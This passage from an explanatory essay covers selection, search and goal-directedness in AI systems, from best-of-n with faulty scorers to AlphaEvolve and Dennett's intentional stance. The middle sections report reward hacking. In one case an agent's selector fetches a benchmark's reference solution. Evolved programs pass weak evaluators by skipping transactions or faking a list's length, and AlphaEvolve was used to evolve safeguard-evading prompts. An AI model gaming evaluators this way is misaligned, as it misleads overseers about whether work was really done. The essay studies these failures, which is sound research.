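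Going from 1 candidate to 75 with the accurate simulator raised the share of tasks completed safely from 43.8 to 49.8 percent and cut the share with a safety violation from 10.3 to 4.5 percent. With the faulty simulators, safe completion still rose to 47.0 percent, but violations fell only to 9.1 percent. The simulator errors therefore removed most of the safety benefit of selection, but the robot still did no worse overall than without selection.

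Some individual tasks went much worse. With position noise, the robot's success at handing over a can of soda fell from 50 percent with 5 candidates to 10 percent with 75. When the simulated arm was too weak, violations in a banana-placing task rose from 40 percent with 5 candidates to 80 percent with 50. Khattar and colleagues chose these examples after seeing the results, and each figure comes from ten runs, so they show that such declines can happen but not how often.

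The scores of the chosen movements became too optimistic. With position noise and 75 candidates, the simulator gave the chosen movements an average score of 0.190, while an accurate simulator gave them 0.020. The experimenters also counted the decisions in which the robot chose a movement that the simulator rated safe but that broke a safety rule. In one set of saved decisions, this count rose from 95 with 5 candidates to 161 with 75. Part of that rise may have another cause, because the count for 5 candidates leaves out 268 decisions in which none of the first 5 was rated safe, while the count for 75 leaves out none. This problem doesn't arise with the other two errors, where the count rose from 17 to 50 and from 16 to 42.

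A filter that rejects every movement predicted to be unsafe can't catch these cases, because the prediction itself is wrong. When the selector picked at random with a bias towards high scores, safe completion with the weak simulated arm rose slightly, from 48.7 to 53.0 percent. That is higher than the accurate simulator achieved by always taking the top score. Even an accurate prediction of the next five steps is only a rough guide to finishing the task.

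### Agents selected turn by turn

*On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (Bhandari, Gupta and colleagues, 2026), another study from the same month, found almost no hacking. In it, a language model works through tasks at a command line. At each turn it proposes 4 or 8 possible commands, a second language model picks the one it rates most likely to make real progress, and only that command runs. The experimenters tried two generators and two selectors on 89 tasks, four times each.

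Selection raised the weaker generator's success rate from 47.5 percent to 52.8 percent with 4 candidates and 55.2 percent with 8. The stronger generator's rate rose from 73.3 percent to 77.9 percent with 4 candidates and 76.7 percent with 8. Attempts took 40 to 50 percent fewer turns because the selectors passed over purely exploratory commands and ones that repeated a failure. However, the extra drafts and the selector's reasoning increased token use by a factor of 3.6 to 8.7.

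To check for cheating, Bhandari and colleagues had another language model examine all 2,300 successful attempts for signs such as tampering with the tests or copying a published solution. It flagged 17. The rate was 0.9 percent without selection and 0.7 percent with it, and fewer cases occurred with 8 candidates than with 4. With so few cases, selection could still modestly increase or reduce cheating. The model that checked for cheating also belonged to the same family as one of the selectors, so both may miss the same kinds of cheating.

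In one of the 17 cases, the selector itself chose the shortcut. The task was ambiguous, and the selector picked a command that tried to reach the benchmark's public code repository, reasoning that the expected answer was probably defined there. Over the next few turns, it picked commands that downloaded the repository and read the reference solution.

The small number of candidates alone probably doesn't explain the low rate. The robot had up to 75 candidates and the arithmetic experiment up to 512, but these agents select at every turn, which compounds the effect of selection. For example, a straight walk of 20 steps north has a base probability of about one in a trillion. Picking the best of 16 complete random walks would almost never produce it, but picking the best of 16 random moves at each step produces it 82 percent of the time. In the command-line study, 8 candidates over about 34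 turns makes about 270 drafts per attempt. If 1 percent of those drafts had been shortcuts and the selector had always picked them, more than nine in ten attempts would have included one. Either the generators produced shortcuts much more rarely than that, or the selectors usually didn't pick them.

The quality of the scorer probably explains much of the difference. Both selectors were stronger at these tasks than the generators whose commands they judged. They read the task description, compared the candidates, gave reasons, and sometimes caught a command that would have broken a task rule. The scorers in the other experiments were small networks trained on limited or noisy data, or simulators with deliberate errors. The robot study supports this explanation most directly, since the same policy with the same 75 candidates did well when the simulator was accurate.

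The studies also counted different kinds of hacking. In the robot and arithmetic experiments, the hacked scorer was also the selector. The judge in the command-line study looked for attempts that cheated the benchmark's final tests, which played no part in choosing commands. A command that scored well with the selector but achieved nothing would count there as a failed task, not a hack. Such commands might explain part of the stronger generator's slight drop between 4 and 8 candidates, although the drop is small enough to be chance and more attempts ran out of time with 8. The figure of 17 in 2,300 is therefore good evidence that a capable selector needn't push an agent into cheating on its tests, but weaker evidence that nothing exploited the selector.

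### One fault, three routes

Wahi compares three ways a fault in a scorer can shape behaviour: training can change the weights, selection can change which outputs are kept, and an optimiser can rewrite the prompt. If a scorer overrates long answers, training makes the model wordier, selection keeps the wordiest drafts, and prompt revision adds an instruction to elaborate. The results may look the same to a user. None of the three requires anything in the system to represent the fault, because each only has to keep whatever scores well.

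The work is a framework paper that reports no new experiments on language models. It relies on published findings, some short proofs and a numerical example with five possible outputs, where average true quality is 0.31 before any optimisation. One faulty scorer overrates two bad outputs that are rare in the base model. Best-of-n under this scorer raises quality to 0.68 at eight draws. With more draws, it selects the rarer bad output more often, and quality falls towards 0.10. A stand-in for training follows a similar curve. A stand-in for prompt revision ends at 0.60 because it cannot fully reach the bad outputs.

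A second faulty scorer overrates an output that already makes up half of what the base model produces. On Wahi's figures, quality under best-of-n falls to 0.18 with just two draws, and the limited prompt method also does badly, ending at about 0.04. Staying close to the base model therefore doesn't protect against a scorer that overrates outputs the base model often produces. Wahi concludes that none of the three routes is safest in general. The example supports this conclusion but doesn't show how often real scorers have each kind of fault.

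Real systems often use the routes one after another. Suppose a revised prompt raises the share of misleading drafts from 0.1 to 1 percent. With 100 drafts per message, the share of sent messages that are misleading rises from under 10 percent to 63 percent. The divergence bound still holds, but only relative to the model with its new prompt, so someone who checked only the selector would miss the effect of the new prompt. If the developers then train the model on the sent messages, it will tend to mislead on its first draft, and switching off the selector will no longer help.

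## Selecting repeatedly: tree search and evolutionary search

Best-of-n can make an output at most n times as likely, but this limit doesn't apply to a search that builds each round on what the previous round kept. A small example shows how large the difference can be.

Suppose the target is one particular string of 20 ones and zeros, and the scorer counts how many bits of a candidate match it. A generator that picks every bit at random needs about a million draws on average to produce the target (2^20, or 1,048,576). Suppose instead that we keep one current string, flip a randomly chosen bit, and accept the change only if the score rises. If ten bits are wrong at the start, half of all flips are improvements, so the first improvement takes two tries on average. When only one bit is still wrong, one flip in 20 helps, so the last improvement takes 20 tries. Adding up the ten stages gives

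20/10 + 20/9 + … + 20/2 + 20/1 ≈ 59 tries.

If we spent 59 tries on independent draws, the best would typically have 15 bits right, and the chance of drawing the target would be about one in 18,000. Flipping one bit at a time reaches the target within 59 tries about 60 percent of the time.

The flips are as random at the end of the search as at the start, and the scorer doesn't change either. Only the current string changes, so it holds the progress. If someone erases it, the search has to start again, even with the same generator and scorer. If someone changes the target in the scorer halfway through, the string starts moving towards the new target, because the scorer sets the direction.

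This example is unusually easy for two reasons. First, the scorer gives partial credit. If it checked only whether the whole string matched, a search that started with two or more wrong bits would never move, because no single flip would raise the score. Second, each bit counts separately, so some flip always helps until the string matches. In harder problems, a candidate may be better than all its neighbours but still far from the best one, and a search that accepts only improvements gets stuck there. Tree search and evolutionary search reduce this risk by keeping many partial results instead of one.

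### Tree search guided by a network

AlphaGo Zero is a program for the board game Go that the company DeepMind published in 2017. As Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe it, a single network takes in a board position and returns a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the current player's chance of winning. Before each move, the program runs many simulations (1,600 in its first training run), which work as follows:

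1. The simulation starts at the current position and follows moves that are already in the tree. At each position, it takes the move with the highest total of two numbers. One is the average estimate from all positions examined beyond that move. The other is a bonus proportional to P/(1 + N), where P is the network's probability for the move and N is the number of earlier visits.
2. When the simulation reaches a position that is new to the tree, it runs the network on it once and stores the result.
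3. It carries the new estimate back along the path, updating the average and the visit count of every move on the way.
4. After the last simulation, the program chooses a move with a probability that rises with its visit count.

The bonus directs the first visits to moves that the network rates as likely, but a move's bonus shrinks each time the search visits it. If a likely move leads to bad positions, the search therefore shifts to other moves. Results from deep in the tree change what the search examines next, which never happens in best-of-n. The search's progress is stored in the tree's counts and averages, while the network's weights stay fixed.

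Silver and colleagues also tested the network without search, always playing its most probable move. It reached an Elo rating of 3,055, on a scale where a 200-point lead corresponds to winning about three games in four. With five seconds of search per move, the program reached 5,185. If we extend the Elo formula to a gap that large, the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the full program. The network alone was still almost as strong as the version of AlphaGo that beat the European champion in 2015, which used search and was rated 3,144.

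Unlike the walker's generator, AlphaGo Zero's network supplies both the proposals and the scores, so its weights favour winning moves even without the search. If an engineer reversed the sign of the scores, the search would steer towards losing, against move probabilities that still favoured good play.

### Playing without search

The gain from search varies a great deal between programs.

| Program | Network alone | With search | Search per move | Gain |
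|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero (Go) | 3,055 | 5,185 | 5 seconds | 2,130 |
| KataGo (Go) | about 2,738 | about 4,500 | 512 simulations | 1,762 |
| AlphaZero (chess) | 1,777 | 2,470 | 400 simulations | 693 |
| Leela Chess Zero (chess) | 2,292 | 2,858 | 400 simulations | 566 |
| A 2026 chess network | 1,658 | 3,251 | 100,000 simulations | 1,593 |

Only the AlphaZero and Leela ratings share a scale, because both programs played in a tournament that Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues ran for *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024). *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) provides the KataGo estimates, which put the network alone at the level of a weak professional and the program with more than 128 simulations per move above every human. The last row comes from *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), where the final tenfold increase in search added only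 137 points. A much smaller network, trained to copy the larger one, reached 2,873 with the same 100,000 simulations, so a weak network can limit the result even when the search is very long.

Some recent networks play chess well without tree search. Ruoss and colleagues trained one on about 15 billion evaluations of chess moves by Stockfish, a leading program that uses search. The network was rated 2,299 in their tournament and 2,895 in fast online games against people. They call this grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master", because online ratings run well above face-to-face ones and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls.

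*Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports a network rated 2,374 when it plays its most probable move and 2,466 when it evaluates the position after every legal move and picks the best. The higher rating is close to AlphaZero's with 400 simulations, although the two ratings come from separate tournaments. The second way of playing is still selection, because the network scores the legal moves as candidates. Ruoss and colleagues' network also plays this way, so a player described as "searchless" can still have a selector.

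Unlike the selected walker, these chess programs keep their direction without the search, playing less well but still playing to win. However, much of this ability comes from earlier searches, because developers trained the networks to imitate programs that search. Some search may also remain inside the network. Miłosz and colleagues cite evidence that one of Leela's networks looks ahead to later moves in its internal calculations.

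### Evolutionary search with a language model

AlphaEvolve applies repeated selection to computer programs. The user supplies a problem description, a simple starting program and an evaluation function that the system can't modify (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*). In each round, AlphaEvolve takes some of the better programs from a database, puts them into a prompt with their scores and the user's advice, and asks a language model for code edits to improve one of them. The evaluation function runs the edited program and scores it. The new program then joins the database, so later prompts can include it.

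Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) point out in *ThetaEvolve* that AlphaEvolve never updates the model's weights. The progress made over thousands of rounds is stored in the database, so if someone emptied it, the same model would have to begin again from the starting program.

For their mathematical problems, Georgiev and colleagues mostly evolved programs that are themselves search procedures. Each program has a fixed time, such as 100 seconds, to improve on the best mathematical object found so far, and is scored by the best object it finds. One slow call to the language model can therefore start a fast numerical search through millions of candidates. Programs that explore widely may score best early in a run, and programs that make fine adjustments may score best later. Several specialised programs, run in sequence, often produce the final object, so no single program or model call contains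 all the steps that led to it.

Like the 20-bit search, AlphaEvolve needs partial credit. Bäuerle and colleagues, who followed 11 mathematicians through more than 2,300 experiments, quote a discussion about one that had stalled. The user wanted to slice every edge of a shape with as few planes as possible. A member of the AlphaEvolve team explained that the score didn't show whether the search was going in the right direction. They considered giving credit for slicing most of the edges, with a high penalty for each one missed. The user warned that slicing 99 percent of the edges is a very different problem from slicing all of them, so a score that is easier to improve might lead the search away from a solution to the original problem.

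The scorer holds less of the target here than in the 20-bit example, because the user also states what they want in the prompt. Georgiev and colleagues used AlphaEvolve to look for small Nikodym sets, in which every point of a finite space lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. In a plane with q² points, AlphaEvolve's first constructions left out a number of points that grew roughly like q log q. The researchers then told it that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, but not how to build one. AlphaEvolve immediately found constructions that left out a number of that order, and eventually matched the known result.

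Prompts can also lead the model to make odd proposals. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEvolve to design probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. Probes are small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity. Late in the run, the best programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". Kramár and colleagues suspect this came from a prompt that had asked the model for a crazy idea that nobody else would think of.

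### What the model and the loop contribute

Georgiev and colleagues tested the model's contribution by replacing it with one that cost about 1/15 as much per input token and 1/30 as much per output token. On a fairly simple problem about functions, the cheaper model needed about twice as many calls but was still the most economical choice, beating the best published bound for a few dollars. On the harder Nikodym problem, it failed to find the most elaborate constructions. Runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that mixed in cheaper ones, perhaps because the weaker models added variety.

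The loop can therefore make up for a weaker model by making more attempts, but only if the model sometimes proposes a necessary step. Changing the model affected how fast the search progressed and how far it could go, but the evaluator still determined which results counted as better.

A well-designed loop can produce strong results with a small model. Wang and colleagues used a model with 8 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have, and a database of up to 10,000 programs. Their system beat AlphaEvolve's results on two problems. One was to fit 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible, and the system reached 2.635983 against AlphaEvolve's 2.635863. It also beat AlphaEvolve on this problem in runs that left the model's weights unchanged.

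Repeated selection doesn't always justify the extra tokens it uses. An evolutionary prompt has to include earlier programs, so one proposal uses about six times as many tokens as an independent attempt. Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, compared three evolutionary methods with independent sampling on five tasks, using the same number of tokens for each. With GPT-5 mini, evolution's lead was at most 5 percent in 12 of the 15 combinations of method and task, including one where it was slightly behind. It led by 23 to 28 percent in the other three, all on a geometry problem where editing a good program kept producing better ones. On three of the tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, the lead ranged from 6 to 59 percent. These figures may understate the value of evolution, because its scores were still rising when the comparison stopped.

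### Programs that exploit the evaluator

A repeated search can get stuck on a fault in its scorer. Suppose a bug in the 20-bit scorer gives full marks to any string that begins with 0000. If a random flip produces such a string, the search keeps it, and no later flip can raise the score. The search then ends with a string that has full marks but is probably wrong.

Georgiev and colleagues observed what they call a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve. Some evaluators were supposed to check that a condition held everywhere, such as a function never being negative, but tested it only at separate points. A function that is negative between those points can pass. Such a function may never appear in the language model's input or output, because a numerical search inside one of the evolved programs can find it.

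When Kramár and colleagues searched over about 2,500 probe designs, a probe's score depended partly on the random numbers used to start its training. They believe that a large early improvement came from lucky draws, and they reduced the problem by training each design several times. In a separate project, they used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts meant to get past a model's safeguards. The evaluator counted a missing response as a success, so early runs sometimes produced prompts long enough to crash the servers. Counting a missing response as a failure reduced the problem.

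*Evolution or Illusion* (Oved, Pony et al., 2026) describes an exploit in a scheduling task. The programs had to order three batches of 100 transactions to finish quickly. The evaluator checked that no transaction appeared twice but not that every transaction appeared. The winning program scheduled one transaction from each batch and skipped the other 99. It scored 21,277, while the best program that scheduled everything scored 4,386. This exploit appeared in two of the 40 runs of one evolutionary method. The best program from another method dropped about 45 transactions from one batch and scored 4,973.

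Selection then spread the trick. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring programs all used it, and more than a third of all candidates reached its score. Oved and colleagues found no such exploits in 240 runs on two other tasks, the geometry problem and a circle-packing problem, whose evaluators checked the programs' output properly.

In the most inventive case, a mathematician in Bäuerle and colleagues' study reported that the system had created a new type of list and "updated the meaning of length". The published account gives no more detail, but the general method is familiar to programmers. In Python, a program can define its own type of list and choose what number is returned when other code checks its length. An evaluator that counts items this way would accept a false number, even though its own code was unchanged. Reward hacking was common in the study, even though a second language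 model checked each experiment for known loopholes before it began.

### Did the model see the flaw?

The model may have noticed the flaw and written these exploits to use it, or it may have written the code for another reason and the loop may have kept it because it scored well.

The second explanation is enough for the lucky probes, since the model couldn't have known which random numbers would help. The long prompts may have a similar origin. If longer prompts tended to work better, the search would have favoured length until the servers failed, whether or not the model foresaw the crash. Skipping transactions is harder to classify, because a program can drop items through an ordinary bug. The false length is the strongest evidence that the model saw a flaw, because code that misreports a length has little use except to affect whatever reads that length. Even then, the model may have treated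 a higher score as the task it had been given, so noticing the flaw wouldn't show that it meant to cheat the user.

The number of copies is poor evidence for either explanation, because once a program has the top score, the search includes it in later prompts as an example to build on. The model may then preserve the trick without recognising it. The call that first produced the exploit is more useful evidence.

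If the system saved the model's written reasoning from that call, a remark there about the evaluator's missing check would be good evidence that the model had noticed it. The lack of such a remark would be weaker evidence that it hadn't, since models don't write down everything that affects their output. Neither of Oved and colleagues' papers examines the reasoning. A more direct test is to repeat the call many times with the same parent program, showing the model the faulty evaluator in half the runs and a corrected one in the other half. If the exploit appears equally often in both halves, the model is probably not responding to the flaw.

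Comparing models gives weaker evidence. The best program skipped transactions in 3 of 120 scheduling runs with GPT-5 mini, while Oved and colleagues found no such program among 118 winners with Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini may propose such programs less often. But if its true rate were also 3 in 120, the chance of seeing none would be about 5 percent, and a lower rate could just as easily come from fewer bugs as from a weaker tendency to exploit the flaw.

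An engineer who only wants a valid schedule can fix the evaluator without knowing which explanation is right. The distinction matters more to someone who plans to use the same model elsewhere. If the model produced the exploit by chance and the loop kept it, the exploit remains only in that run's database, whereas a model that looks for gaps in evaluators and exploits them may do so in any loop that uses it.

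## The intentional stance: a goal is what best predicts the behaviour

On Dennett's account of belief and desire, a system has a goal if we can reliably predict its behaviour by treating it as having that goal, whatever is going on inside it.

*Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's next move. From the physical stance, we apply the laws of nature to the machine's physical state. The calculation is too long to be practical, so people use this stance mostly for breakdowns, such as predicting that the computer won't respond because it isn't plugged in. From the design stance, we assume that the machine works as designed and follow the instructions in its program. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent. We decide what goals and information it should have, then predict the move that would be best given them. This fails whenever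 the program plays badly, but a human opponent of a strong program may have no other method.

All three stances work for the selected walker. Someone with its code can take the design stance, but would need the generator's random numbers to predict a particular step. A bystander who expects it to head for the red square is taking the intentional stance. The intentional stance also works for the trained walker, but the design stance is little help there because the rules are hard to read from the weights.

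### Free choice, objective success

In 1971 Dennett held that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of the person predicting it. This seems to let anything have a goal. A lectern, for example, stays where a rational agent would stay if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted to remain there. Dennett (1981) replies in *True Believers* that attributing these states to the lectern gives us no new predictive power, because we already knew it would stay put and made up a belief and a desire to fit.

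The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the opposite worry. Martians with perfect physics could predict every human movement from the particles alone, so perhaps we have beliefs only from the point of view of less capable observers. Dennett answers that the Martians would miss something real. They could predict each finger movement of a stockbroker ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market, and the Martians wouldn't see what these cases have in common. Dennett writes that "the decision to adopt the intentional stance is free," but that whether it succeeds is an objective fact.

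In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) makes this more precise with an image of 900 dots. Each row has ten black dots, then ten white ones, and so on. Sending the image dot by dot takes 900 bits. Describing the stripes takes far fewer, even if we also have to list some dots that are the wrong colour. For Dennett, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than the dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has found that description. With enough wrong dots, describing the stripes and listing the exceptions is no shorter than listing every dot, and no pattern is left.

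His larger example is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off depending on how many of their neighbours are on. A big enough arrangement of cells can act as a computer, so it could play chess. Predicting its move cell by cell would mean following trillions of cells through hundreds of thousands of steps, but someone who recognised the chess program could look for a good move instead. The goal of checkmate helps to predict what the whole arrangement will do, but not what any single cell will do.

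The philosopher Jerry Fodor held that beliefs are real only if matching structures exist in the brain. Dennett thinks beliefs can be real patterns in behaviour without such structures, because many small causes can add up to orderly behaviour that none of them resembles. If he is right, failing to find a goal inside a network doesn't prove that the network has none.

### Agents and devices

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turn the intentional stance into a calculation. They describe a device by a rule that gives an output for each input, and an agent by the goal it pursues. Any system can be described either way, so they compare how well each description predicts its behaviour.

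Each side predicts with a mixture, a weighted average over many possibilities. The device mixture averages over input-output rules, while the agent mixture averages over goals and error rates, since a real agent doesn't always choose the best action. The observer starts with equal confidence in the two mixtures, watches the system act and applies Bayes' rule, which shifts the odds towards the mixture that assigned the higher probability to the observed actions.

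We can try this on ten moves of the walker. To simplify, suppose the only possible goal is the red square, the only possible device picks each of the four directions with equal probability, and exactly one direction is best at each step. Any particular series of ten moves from the device then has a probability of 1/4^10, or about one in a million.

The agent takes the best move with probability 1 − ε and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. We don't know the error rate ε, so we average over all values from 0 to 1. If all ten moves are the best ones, we average (1 − ε)^10, which gives 1/11. The odds in favour of "agent" are therefore

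4^10/11 ≈ 95,000 to 1.

If only three moves are best, averaging (1 − ε)^3 × (ε/3)^7 over ε gives a probability of about one in 2.9 million. The probability under the device is about 2.75 times as high.

| Best moves out of ten | Verdict | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Agent | 95,000 to 1 |
| 9 | Agent | 3,200 to 1 |
| 5 | Agent | 1.6 to 1 |
| 3 | Device | 2.75 to 1 |
| 0 | Agent | 1.6 to 1 |

The selected walker takes the best move all ten times in about 90 percent of trials, while the unselected walker typically takes it three times out of ten. So the loop counts as an agent and the generator does not. The evidence that the generator is not an agent is weak, though. Even if it took the best move in 25 of 100 moves, the odds against its being an agent would be only about 9 to 1. An agent that errs three-quarters of the time behaves exactly like the random device, so the agent hypothesis can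 never become much less probable than the random one.

The last row looks odd because a walker that never takes the best move still narrowly counts as an agent seeking the red square. This happens because the average includes agents that err every time. The walker with the reversed scorer would fall in this row. If we added "get away from the red square" to the list of goals, that goal would explain that walker's moves far better.

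Orseau and colleagues tested a fuller version on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons as possible goals. As a device, the triangle would react to the kind of cell ahead and to its own last move. The method classified a triangle that ran in circles as a device, and also one that turned whenever it met a wall. It classified one that went straight to a balloon as an agent, with odds of about 940 to 1. Another took 66 steps on a route that could be done in 36, and the method still classified it as an agent because the balloon was hard to reach. The method gave 100 random moves a 92 percent probability of coming from a device, although neither description predicted them well.

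### More than one bearer

On this view, a system has a goal if attributing that goal to it helps us predict its behaviour, so several overlapping systems can qualify at once. Orseau and colleagues note that AlphaGo's policy network, which proposes moves, plays Go at a high level even without tree search. It only reacts to the current position, but a mechanical description of it would be mostly a long list of seemingly arbitrary weights, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts well. We can therefore take the intentional stance toward the network alone as well as toward the full program. The trained walker qualifies for the same reason, and the conversation threads that Chalmers proposes could qualify wherever a goal predicts their behaviour well.

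The walker's selector, which receives 16 moves and returns one, is a borderline case. We can predict its choices by saying that it wants the walker to be near the red square or, just as briefly, that it returns the move with the lowest calculated distance. Orseau and colleagues make the same point about a thermostat, which we can describe equally simply as reacting to the temperature or as trying to control it.

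Dennett points out that a thermostat's control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if someone connected it to different inputs and outputs. Its states concern room temperature only because of what it is connected to. Likewise, code that picks the lowest of 16 numbers concerns the red square only because the rest of the loop supplies distances and carries out the choice. This favours the loop over the selector as the bearer of the goal.

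### Lookup tables, luck and rival explanations

Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that two systems could behave identically in every actual and possible circumstance, yet differ in intelligence because they process information differently. His example is a machine that converses by looking up replies in a table. A conversation of limited length allows only finitely many sensible exchanges, so a large enough table could contain them all.

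We can build a walker like this with a table that lists the best move for every combination of its position and the red square's. On a grid of 100 by 100 cells, the table would have 100 million entries. The walker would go straight to the square without calculating any distance, and ten of its moves would give the same odds of 95,000 to 1.

A follower of Dennett can accept that verdict. "It heads for the red square" is much shorter than 100 million table entries, so the pattern is real by the standard of *Real Patterns*. Block's argument is also about intelligence, which a system might lack while still being goal-directed. But the two walkers behave the same only on the grid that the table covers. On a larger grid, the distance calculation still works, but the table has no entries for the added squares. Anyone who needs to predict behaviour in new conditions therefore has a reason to examine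 the mechanism, even if the goal predicts perfectly in the old ones.

Luck is another problem. About one in a million unselected walkers would take the best move ten times in a row and so count as an agent under the calculation. Further observation corrects the mistake slowly. If the lucky walker then behaves normally, the odds don't return to even until it has made about 70 moves in all.

The conclusion also depends on the observer's starting beliefs. An observer who thought that only one walker in a million was an agent would, after ten best moves, give this one about a 9 percent chance of being an agent. Ten more best moves would raise the odds to over 50,000 to 1 in favour, so disagreements due to starting beliefs shrink as evidence accumulates.

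The choice of rival explanations can matter more. If all ten moves were north, a device that tends to repeat its last move explains them well. With the kind of device mixture that Orseau and colleagues used, the odds in favour of "agent" are 26 to 1, down from 95,000 to 1. If we then move the red square due east of the walker and the walker goes east ten times, the odds rise to about 42,000 to 1, because the same goal explains both halves of the walk while the device has to learn a new habit.

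In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, the philosopher Jonathan Bennett thinks we should use intentional terms only when they unify episodes that would otherwise have nothing in common, and that this excludes thermostats. The walker's turn to the east is a modest example of such unity.

The contrast between agents and devices would weaken again if "device" covered every possible computer program. Some of those programs contain a planner with a goal, so describing an agent as a device would add only the fixed length of that planner to the description. Orseau and colleagues suggest also penalising programs that take a long time to run. But their method doesn't penalise the planning in an agent description, so everything might then look like an agent, and they propose an extra penalty on goals to compensate. The observer has to choose the class of devices and the penalties before seeing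 any behaviour.

### A measure of goal-directedness

Instead of a probability that something is an agent, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, calculate how strongly its behaviour points to a given goal. They call the result maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. In their main example, a mouse stands between two places, one of which has cheese, and it can go left or right. The calculation has three steps:

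1. For every average level of success that a mouse could reach, find the most random behaviour that reaches it. This covers both skilled and clumsy pursuers of the goal, and assumes nothing else about them.
2. Choose whichever of these behaviours best predicts the real mouse, measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices.
3. Subtract the score that a uniformly random guess would get.

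A mouse that goes towards the cheese 80 percent of the time scores −0.50 − (−0.69) = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards it scores 0.69 (log 2), the maximum for a choice between two options. A mouse that moves at random scores 0.

With four directions, the maximum is log 4, or 1.39. The selected walker scores about 1.32 per move, and the generator scores exactly 0. MEG uses the probabilities of the moves rather than a single run, so a lucky run doesn't raise the score if we know those probabilities. The reversed walker also scores about 1.32 for the goal of reaching the red square, because under MEG reliably avoiding an outcome is just as goal-directed as reliably achieving it. MacDermott and colleagues note that a minus sign could distinguish the two.

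A walker that always goes north gets the maximum score if the red square is always due north, but scores 0 if the square is equally likely to lie in any of the four directions. We therefore have to vary the circumstances to tell a goal from a coincidence.

MEG also falls when a goal is easy to achieve. MacDermott and colleagues tested this on a small grid with a cliff by enlarging the target from one square to a strip along the edges. Players that were perfect at reaching the target had lower MEG as the target grew, because more ways of playing would have succeeded. Their MEG stayed high when the experimenters searched for the goal that best fitted the players' behaviour. That goal could be to reach only the nearest target squares, which is harder to do by accident.

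Means and ends can be hard to separate. If a shop's messages affect sales only through clicks, MacDermott and colleagues' results imply that the system must appear at least as goal-directed towards clicks as towards sales. So we can't determine from a high score for clicks whether the system would still pursue them if they stopped leading to sales.

The walker's generator is uniformly random, like the baseline in the third step, so the loop's MEG measures what the selector adds. In a loop built on a language model, the score would also include what the base model adds. To isolate the selector's contribution, we would have to use the base model's probabilities as the baseline, as with best-of-n.

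MacDermott and colleagues stress that the score depends on which outcomes we measure. Any system that always gives the same output in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of producing exactly those outputs, so measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text would tell us little. If we leave out the outcome a system pursues, the score will be misleadingly low. Two nearly identical systems can also get very different scores if an early difference leads them into different situations. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that a causal test, which checks how a system's behaviour responds to interventions, might separate true goals from spurious ones.

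### The case against an objective measure

In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard argue that no such measure can be objective. They begin with cases where seeking a goal looks the same as behaving randomly. A mouse may be looking for cheese on a grid that has none, a stone may crave cheese but be unable to move, and a mouse may want to reach a black hole that will swallow it whichever way it goes. We can't tell from a score of 0 whether the goal is missing or makes no difference to the behaviour. MacDermott and colleagues largely accept this, since they interpret the score as evidence for a goal, and the lack of such evidence doesn't count as evidence that there is no goal.

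A more serious problem is how precisely to state the goal. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. More tests can settle some of these questions. For example, when the walker gets stuck behind a wall, "reduce the calculated distance" predicts its behaviour better than "reach the red square". But we can always split the goal that fits best into more specific ones, and no finite set of tests will rule out every alternative.

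The example with two mice concerns the assumption that only one agent is present. A mouse that moves away from the cheese may be bluffing its rival or may have a poor sense of smell, and each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. Methods from game theory can handle some of these cases, but the amount of calculation grows exponentially. This is a strong objection to using MEG where agents interact, but it shows only that the mice's goals are hard to calculate, not that they depend on the observer.

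Rajcic and Søgaard also failed to identify a network's goal by looking inside it. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two simple tasks, then trained a classifier to tell from a network's raw weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. They conclude that the same goal can take so many forms in the weights that most pairs of goals become indistinguishable, though they concede that the classifier's limitations may explain the result. The second explanation seems at least as likely, because the weights fully determine what each network does, and running the networks on examples from both tasks might have revealed the difference.

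Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the observer has to choose the outcomes, the rival explanations and the level of detail, so a system has no single correct score. But once the observer has made those choices, the score is as objective as Dennett says a stance's success is. Two people who make the same choices and watch the same walker should get the same score.

Dennett thinks that some disagreements about a person's beliefs and desires have no answer. He imagines two people, Brown and Jones, who attribute different beliefs and desires to a woman called Ella. Both predict her well over the years and treat their failures as noise, but they fail on different occasions and may disagree even about what she will do in a life-or-death decision. One of them will be right then, but the other may have been right just as often before. Dennett holds that there may be no further fact about which set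 of beliefs and desires is really hers.

### Many admissible interpretations

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, prove a stronger result of this kind. They define an interpretation as an imagined environment together with a success event, and call it permissible if the system's behaviour maximises the chance that the event happens at least once in that environment. The imagined environment represents the system's beliefs and needn't resemble the real one. Every system has at least one permissible interpretation, and most have many.

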